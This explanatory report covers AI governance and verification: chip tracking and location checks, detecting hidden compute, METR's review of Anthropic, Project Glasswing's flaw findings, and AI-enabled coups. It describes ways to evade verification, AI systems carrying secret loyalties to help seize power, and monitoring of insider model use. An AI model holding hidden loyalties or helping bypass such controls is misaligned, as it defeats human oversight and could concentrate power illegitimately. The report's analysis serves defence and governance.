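Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that high costs and changing access rules make it almost impossible for small and medium-sized companies to use the most advanced American models consistently. The experts Axios interviewed thought that companies could defend themselves without them, so lacking access may matter less than it appears. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources. It is starting with American water systems, electricity grids, local governments and smaller banks, and plans to extend the programme to partner countries.

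Access controls also give AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access can find flaws that its competitors may miss. OpenAI's published criteria for Daybreak include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This criterion gives OpenAI much discretion and may favour large firms.

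Anthropic has a further conflict of interest. It sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, and it also decides whether companies that may compete with that product can use the model. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has turned a rival away for this reason, but an applicant who suspected it would struggle to prove it.

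## Engineering studies of checks on AI development

Export controls restrict who can buy AI chips. An international agreement to limit AI development would also have to cover what owners do with the chips, and each side would want evidence that the other was complying. Most proposals would limit computing, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Other proposals set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

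Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of checking such a limit into three tasks: following new chips from the factory, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that declared chips do only permitted work. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as training needs less computing.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all of the advanced circuits, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. An inspectorate could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and shipping to a registered data centre. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, found no technological hurdle to tracking shipments this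 way.

Outsiders can already find out who owns most of the world's leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It matched just 15% of the chips to particular buildings, but it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

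A cheat would therefore benefit most from chips sold before tracking began. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. A million chips of similar speed would be enough for 50 such runs at once. Secretly making new chips is much harder, because a factory for advanced chips is too large and complex to hide. This would be easier if older, simpler chips were enough to train a dangerous model.

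### Checking where a chip is

An owner can move a chip after delivery. To check its location, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A slow reply proves little, because the owner can add a delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this evidence one-sided because it can place a chip near a server but cannot show that the chip is outside a forbidden country.

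A cheat could put a small device near the server to relay messages to a chip far away. Relaying takes time, so the server can reject late replies, but it must allow for ordinary network delays. Each extra millisecond it allows lets the cheat hide the chip about 100 km further away. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a check over mobile-phone networks that, in a simulation, reduced the variation in delays to 2.6 milliseconds and rejected every reply relayed over 300 km.

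In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking through chip hardware their lowest readiness grade, for technology without a working prototype. By September 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald 2026) described a prototype for the H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for location tracking would cost less than $1 million over several years.

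Location checks also reveal little that a chip's owner would want to keep secret. They usually show only which country a chip is in, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that could work out its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area. The main technical weakness is that someone could extract a chip's key and install it in a cheap device, which would answer from the approved site while the real chip worked elsewhere.

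### Recording what a chip does

A chip in the right place may still be used for forbidden work. To let inspectors check, the developer can save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of the intervals and compare the results with the saved copies. If the developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, rerunning 300 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Rerunning them could expose the developer's code and data, so several proposals include cryptographic proofs that would confirm what the chips did without revealing either. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these methods unfinished.

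Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues, who found that the pattern of a data centre's power use over time can show whether it is training a model or running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore use a meter outside the building to check compliance with a ban on training without seeing any code.

An agreement may also need to restrict what finished models do. Barnett and colleagues give the example of stopping AI systems from automating AI research. Inspectors who could tell training apart from other work would still need a way to tell whether a finished model was answering customers' questions or doing AI research, so distinguishability is low here even when they know where every chip is.

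### Rules enforced inside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a second processor to each AI chip and seal both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The added processor could report what the chip had done or block work that broke the rules. For instance, it might stop a training run at an agreed size unless the owner had a licence to continue.

FlexHEGs are still only a design, and rivals would have to trust whoever made them. A government that remembers Crypto AG would be wary of a security processor made by a rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock itself if their results differed. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure, which might need several layers from different makers.

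International inspectors would also watch production and take apart a random sample of finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one device in 1,000. If a cheat had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Illegally training a large model would take many altered devices, but stealing a powerful model might take only one, which the sample would almost certainly miss. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose several more layers of checks.

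Chips already in use lack the extra processor, so anyone planning to cheat could stockpile them. An agreement would have to include a register of these older chips and monitoring for secret clusters.

Verification in Aarne and Petrie's scheme detects cheating, and the scheme relies on retaliation to deter it. Verification alone cannot prevent violations or bind actors who ignore outside pressure. Chips that block forbidden work could stop some violations directly, but they would give great power to whoever controls the rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might use a deliberate flaw in the licensing system to restrict the other bloc's chips.

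### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can already visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with a list, but a cheat might prepare for the visit. According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege in a 2026 US indictment that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro illegally sent servers to China and replaced them with dummies that carried copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the identity of everyone they meet, look for altered labels and test whether the machines work.

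The study rates ten ways of checking compliance with export controls, seven of which appear below. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested most of these checks against anyone determined to cheat.

| Check | What it covers | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shipping documents** | Location | Low | Not invasive |
| **Visits to data centres** | Location | High | Invasive |
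| **Video tours directed by an auditor** | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| **Asking owners to return randomly chosen chips** | Location | High | Relatively invasive |
| **Timing of chips' replies** | Location | High | Not invasive |
| **Comparing declared use with the customer's business** | Use | Low | Not invasive |
| **Auditing the computing that cloud companies supply** | Use | Medium | Relatively invasive |

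All the checks rated highly effective concern where chips are rather than what they are used for. An agreement limiting the number of chips in each country would therefore be easier to verify than one that let countries keep their chips but restricted their research.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can only visit data centres they know about. Satellites can find large ones, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. At 1 MW the cooling equipment resembles a hotel's or a supermarket's, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits in a shipping container. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single analysis of public information,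 so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could hide the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only with great difficulty, and that satellites might detect the ships and construction yards. Hiding them in an ordinary industrial building would be much simpler, because equipment and staff could come and go without attracting attention. A state could also secretly generate the large amount of electricity such a site needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares the 130 MW that 100,000 H100s need with the output of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, which reaches the low hundreds of megawatts.

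Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the speed Parshall assumes, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months, and 10²⁴ in a day and a half. A hidden site could therefore break a very low limit on training almost as soon as it started operating.

Even a data centre in plain view may have unknown users. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that AI companies sometimes keep secret their agreements to rent computing power.

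### How soon would inspectors find a covert project?

A cheater could also spread a training run over many small sites. Each site would train its own copy of the model and periodically share its changes with the others. Parshall estimated how hard it would be to find such a network in the United States, starting with sites of 16 H100s, the largest the draft treaty would leave unregistered.

A 16-chip site uses about 26 kilowatts (kW) including cooling, as much as 20 American households. It would stand out if it had its own electricity meter, because it runs day and night while most businesses use far less power after closing. A careful cheat would hide it behind the meter of a larger business, and Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites use enough power to conceal one.

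Inspectors would then have to visit businesses at random. If k of N possible hosts contain a hidden site, and inspectors visit n of them, the chance of missing every hidden site is about

(1 − n/N)ᵏ.

A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 131 sites. With N = 235,000, inspectors would have to visit about 5,300 businesses, or 2,650 a year for two years, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the sites. Parshall chose two years because, under an agreement that slowed AI progress, better methods would overtake any longer run. The last column of the table assumes the cheat can choose where to hide small sites among much larger businesses.

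| Operations in the covert run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁵** | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| **10²⁶** | 131 | 2,650 | 6,700 |
| **10²⁷** | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. At that rate, except in the worst case, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding part of the 10²⁶ network within about nine weeks. They would need about 19 months to have the same chance of finding part of the 10²⁵ network.

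Algorithmic progress makes cheating harder to detect because it allows smaller training runs, which need fewer sites. If better methods cut the computing needed to train a model from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, inspectors would need nine times as many visits. Parshall uses an estimate that algorithms currently become three times as efficient each year, which would produce a tenfold saving in about two years. If an agreement cut the yearly gain to 50%, the same saving would take almost six years. An agreement that limits computing therefore has to lower its limit over time or slow research as well.

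More efficient chips would also make the search less effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued for five years, a 26 kW site would need about 2.5 kW for the same computing.

The best practical evidence comes from British Columbia, Canada, where cannabis growers in the early 2010s were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much power as 16 H100 chips. The electricity company BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. However, this comparison only reveals stolen electricity, so it would not detect a covert laboratory that paid its bills.

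Parshall's estimates also assume that inspectors recognise every hidden site they visit. If they recognised only half, they would need about twice as many visits. More importantly, the method requires reliable electricity data. It could help a government find a company breaking the law, but a government running the covert project itself could falsify the records. Rivals would then depend more on spies and whistleblowers. Every hidden site needs technicians, electricians and a willing host, any of whom might talk, although thousands of people kept Biopreparat's secret for years.

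Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that threats to sabotage a rival's AI project could also become less reliable if training no longer needs thousands of chips.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders need access to a company's people and internal records to learn how quickly its research is advancing, because counting chips does not show this. METR, a nonprofit in California that tests advanced AI models, had such access to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on model performance, computing used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

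METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that this information could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company had doubled its pace would help its competitors do the same. The removal illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security, because the evidence that would best support METR's conclusion is also what Anthropic most wants to protect.

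As a partial remedy, the two organisations had agreed that METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR says much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion.

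The access still revealed information missing from Anthropic's public statements. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but added that the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

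Anthropic had invited METR in and was not trying to prove that it was keeping a limit. Rival states would find the same arrangement much harder to accept. A Chinese official would have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit's reading of evidence that China could not see. The INF Treaty avoided this problem at one missile factory by using a sensor to check a single thing both sides had agreed on, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring the pace of research.

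### The proposed Manchester Compact

Governments are still discussing general principles. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI. He wants world leaders to agree on safeguards before the 2027 G20 summit in Manchester, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law.

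EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists three elements of the proposed Manchester Compact: human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. A promise to keep humans in control gives other countries no way to confirm that it is being kept, and incident reports depend on the honesty of whoever had the incident. Independent checks could provide some verification if the checkers had access like METR's and rival governments trusted them. Even then, testing the models that companies submit would not reveal a data centre that a government had hidden.

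## Measures that do not depend on catching the misuser first

Even if inspectors cannot find a hidden data centre, governments and companies can reduce what a misuser gains, how many people could misuse a technology in secret, or the harm that follows.

All of these measures make up for weak detection. In the earlier example, with a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 500, even certain detection would not deter a misuser whom others had only a 60% chance of being able to punish. If precautions cut the gain to 200, the misuser has a smaller lead and is easier to punish. If the chance of being able to punish the misuser then rises to 90%, a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter misuse.

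### Giving defenders a lead

Once users install a repair for a software flaw, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw, whether or not anyone has identified them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let organisations responsible for important software use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not available to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls the project a "differential access program". The aim was for defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers got similar models.

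Mozilla provides some of the best evidence that this can work. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla could repair its own code, but volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that other programs rely on. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write repairs. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. These were the figures on 2 November:

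| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| **Possible flaws found by Claude models** | 37,966 |
| **Reviewed by outside security firms** | 6,376 |
| **Confirmed as real by those firms** | 6,009 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 5,087 |
| **Repaired by maintainers** | 629 |

More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some are probably mistaken.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives a harsher count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger listed another 4,866 as reported but not fixed.

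KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 629 is the number of reported flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, while 217 is the number marked "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck's figure for recent repairs is probably much too low. Anthropic's own total was 421 when Garrity (2026) examined the data in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and it rose by 208 to 629 in about two months.

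Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had repaired only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. At 208 repairs every two months, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take about three and a half years. Attackers may have similar tools long before then, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are duplicates or false alarms. Poireault reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Many of the others may be minor. According to Garrity, Claude rated the severity of 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. The public count also leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

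AI could help write the repairs, but this has not worked reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or changed how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws may be easier to repair.

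In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Keeping a long list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous, because anyone who stole it would gain the lead intended for defenders. This is a good reason to withhold the details, but withholding them makes the project hard to assess. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was simply asking people to trust it.

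### Preventing exclusive control

The organisation that gives defenders a lead could also use that lead itself. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, considers an extreme version of this danger. The report concerns future AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as planning strategy, designing weapons and breaking into computers.

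Coups have always needed some soldiers to take part, the rest to stay out of the way, and officials to keep the country running afterwards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check on power if leaders replaced their staff with systems that obeyed only them, built secret loyalties into AI systems, or gained exclusive access to the most capable models.

Exclusive access could arise without anyone plotting it. A company whose models do most of its research might pull far ahead of its competitors, and its chief executive might restrict the newest model to a few people for security reasons. Those people would have the equivalent of millions of expert advisers and programmers, and nobody else would have anything comparable to resist them with. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that such a project would be faster and easier to hide because governments lack oversight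 of models used inside companies.

Forethought recommends sharing access, but how widely depends on what the AI can do.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| **Political and other strategy** | Usually the public |
| **Cybersecurity** | People who protect critical systems first, then others |
| **AI research** | The developer's employees and auditors |
| **Weapons development** | Few people, under the oversight of several government bodies |

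The report also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised supplier cannot control the whole force. Those suppliers would need to use models from different AI developers, because otherwise a single developer's model could plant the same loyalty in all their products.

Inside AI companies, models would have to follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. The company would log how its staff used the models and look for patterns across many sessions. Anyone who wanted to use a version without safeguards would have to do so through a monitored interface or get permission from several people.

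Nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, so the evidence for these measures comes from reasoning and the history of other coups. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research on governments that make seizing power harder by dividing their armed forces between organisations able to check one another.

Dividing control between suppliers may achieve less than it seems. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025), an interview about the report, Davidson said that a plotter might need only 10% of AI systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. With ten equal suppliers, compromising one would then be enough. Having several suppliers protects a country only if the uncompromised systems, or the people in charge of them, resist.

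Divided systems can also make it unclear who is responsible. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems in countries including the United States and China. It finds that centralised systems can contribute to authoritarian rule, and that fragmented systems can too, by spreading accountability among many organisations.

Leaders could also abuse the fear of a coup. An online commenter on Forethought's report suggested that they might use it to justify putting their allies in charge of AI companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They reply that some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that a government cannot change its contracts with AI companies on its own. This reply is persuasive about opportunists, but less so about a head of state willing to ignore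 contracts and courts.

### How widely to share access

Sharing a technology reduces any one holder's lead but adds possible misusers. Suppose that each holder has a 1% chance per year of trying to use it to seize power, and that a sole holder would succeed half the time. With one holder, the annual risk of a successful seizure is 0.5%. With ten holders there would be about ten times as many attempts, so sharing reduces the risk only if each attempt succeeds less than 5% of the time. In general, if each holder's chance of trying stays the same, sharing helps only if it reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds by a larger factor than it increases the number of holders.

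Widespread access to a technology may well remove a misuser's advantage in political strategy, where a plotter's success depends on opponents not having equally good advice. It would not do so with the design for a contagious virus, because having the design does not protect anyone from infection. Cyber abilities fall somewhere in between, since they help defenders only as fast as defenders can repair the flaws they find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe.

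Vetted access spreads a capability beyond one company without giving it to everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for example, describes three levels of access for security professionals, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

Denying everyone access to a dangerous model is also an incomplete safeguard. Forethought points out that one person who got past the restrictions would have exclusive access.

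### Approval by several people and tamper-evident logs

Sharing a model with outsiders does not help if an insider has already altered it. A company can make such changes harder by requiring several people to approve them. If one in ten employees would approve a forbidden change, an insider who needs approval from two randomly chosen colleagues has about a 1% chance of getting it. An executive who can choose the two colleagues has a much better chance.

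*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Suppose a company's board can dismiss the chief executive, its security team can cut off access to a model, and an outside cloud provider can shut down the computers that run it. A chief executive who controls the board and the security team still cannot overrule the cloud provider. The company loses that protection if it moves the model to its own computers.

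Tamper-evident logs make it harder to hide changes to past entries. They use hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and creating a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. Each log entry can include the hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry makes it inconsistent with those that follow. An insider could recalculate all the later hashes, but the last one would then differ from any copy that outsiders had kept.

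Forethought recommends hashing a model's parameters immediately after training and storing the hash in several safe places. Later checks would show whether anyone had altered the model since then, but not whether someone had inserted a loyalty during training.

In its ledger of software flaws, Anthropic publishes a hash of a flaw's details before it can safely reveal them, so that anyone can later check that the details have not changed. But Anthropic decides what to enter, and a hash cannot reveal that a record was never made. The ledger has entries for only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings.

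### Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can report misuse that no log records. Whistleblowing is a form of detection, but it does not require inspectors to know where to look, and it makes every accomplice a risk to the misuser. Suppose that 50 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 2% chance per year of reporting it. The chance of at least one report in a year is 64%. If better protection doubles each person's chance to 4%, the chance of at least one report rises to 87%. If AI systems do most of the work and only five people know, the same protection raises that chance from 10% to just 18%.

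In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the US financial regulator, the SEC (7%).

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, people who sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it can keep part of the money recovered. Such cases are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were generally unavailable. Health care fraud may also be easier for staff to recognise, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

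In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties because they spoke up. Volkswagen's engineers and the Soviet weapons scientists also had strong reasons to keep quiet.

Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies is growing but incomplete. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who manage safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously within the company. The act offers no rewards for reporting, and its special protections do not cover contractors or employees whose jobs do not involve safety.

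An engineer who discovered a secret loyalty might not qualify either. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that specified kinds of incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that secretly favoured its developer's chief executive might not meet that definition. Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so laws that protect people who report crimes might not apply.

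Rewards for reporting misuse could encourage exaggerated reports, and someone who claims to be exposing misuse could leak a company's secrets to a rival. Paying only for confirmed reports and giving staff a secure official channel would reduce both problems. If the government is the misuser, however, a report made through an official channel may reach the person responsible. Staff would then need an alternative, such as a legislative committee that includes opposition parties.

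### Limiting the damage

Some misuse will succeed despite all these measures. Resilience means being able to withstand it or recover quickly, so that one success is less likely to be decisive.

The shipping company Maersk showed the value of disconnected backups in June 2017, when malicious software called NotPetya disabled its network. The US and British governments later blamed the Russian military for the attack. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, Maersk had about 150 servers that stored essential information about its network and who could use it. Each server backed up the others, but because they were connected, the attack wiped nearly all of them. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Staff used that copy to help rebuild the network, and Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

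Maersk still lost roughly $300 million, and its one copy survived by luck. A company can get the same protection deliberately by keeping some backups offline. Suppose each backup has a 10% chance of failing in an attack. With three backups, the chance of losing them all is 0.1% if they fail independently, but still 10% if anything that destroys one destroys the others. An attacker who hopes to paralyse a rival for months gains much less if the rival recovers in days, even if nobody identifies the attacker.

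Resilience to an epidemic means slowing its spread, because lives, unlike data, cannot be restored from a backup. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, a single case leads to about 9,500 new infections in the tenth round. If cleaner indoor air and good masks each cut transmission by 40%, each infected person infects 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out. These precautions work whether the disease comes from an attack, an accident or nature.

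The main objection to resilience is cost. Governments must pay for clean air and stores of masks for years before an attack that may never come, and they may cut the budget when nothing happens. Resilience also cannot undo every kind of harm. Crypto AG's customers could replace their machines, but foreign intelligence services had already read their messages.

### Not building the technology

Where recovery is impossible, the best safeguard may be not to create the technology. Mirror bacteria are one possible case. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and natural predators might be unable to control them. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Kate Adamala and colleagues argued that nobody should create them unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily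 dangerous. Some of the group had previously worked towards creating mirror life.

Mirror bacteria are a relatively easy case for restraint. Nobody can make them yet, and researchers can pursue many of the likely medical benefits by making mirror molecules without building a whole organism. A country that held back would also have little reason to fear that a rival would gain a useful lead.

Giving up advanced AI is harder to justify, because it has many developers and could bring very large benefits. A company that stops alone prevents the misuse of its own future models but not of its competitors' models. When the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union did not follow. The American decision was still defensible, because the country had other ways to deter an attack and no longer had to worry about theft or accidents involving its own germ weapons. If giving up a technology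 would let a rival gain a decisive advantage, a government will probably want proof that the rival has stopped too, which again requires reliable detection.

Developers can also give up only the most dangerous version of a technology. Forethought suggests that AI companies could avoid training models without safeguards, which would leave insiders with less to steal or misuse. But technical staff often retrain models during ordinary research, and this can remove the safeguards. The company would still have to control who could retrain its models and check what they had changed.
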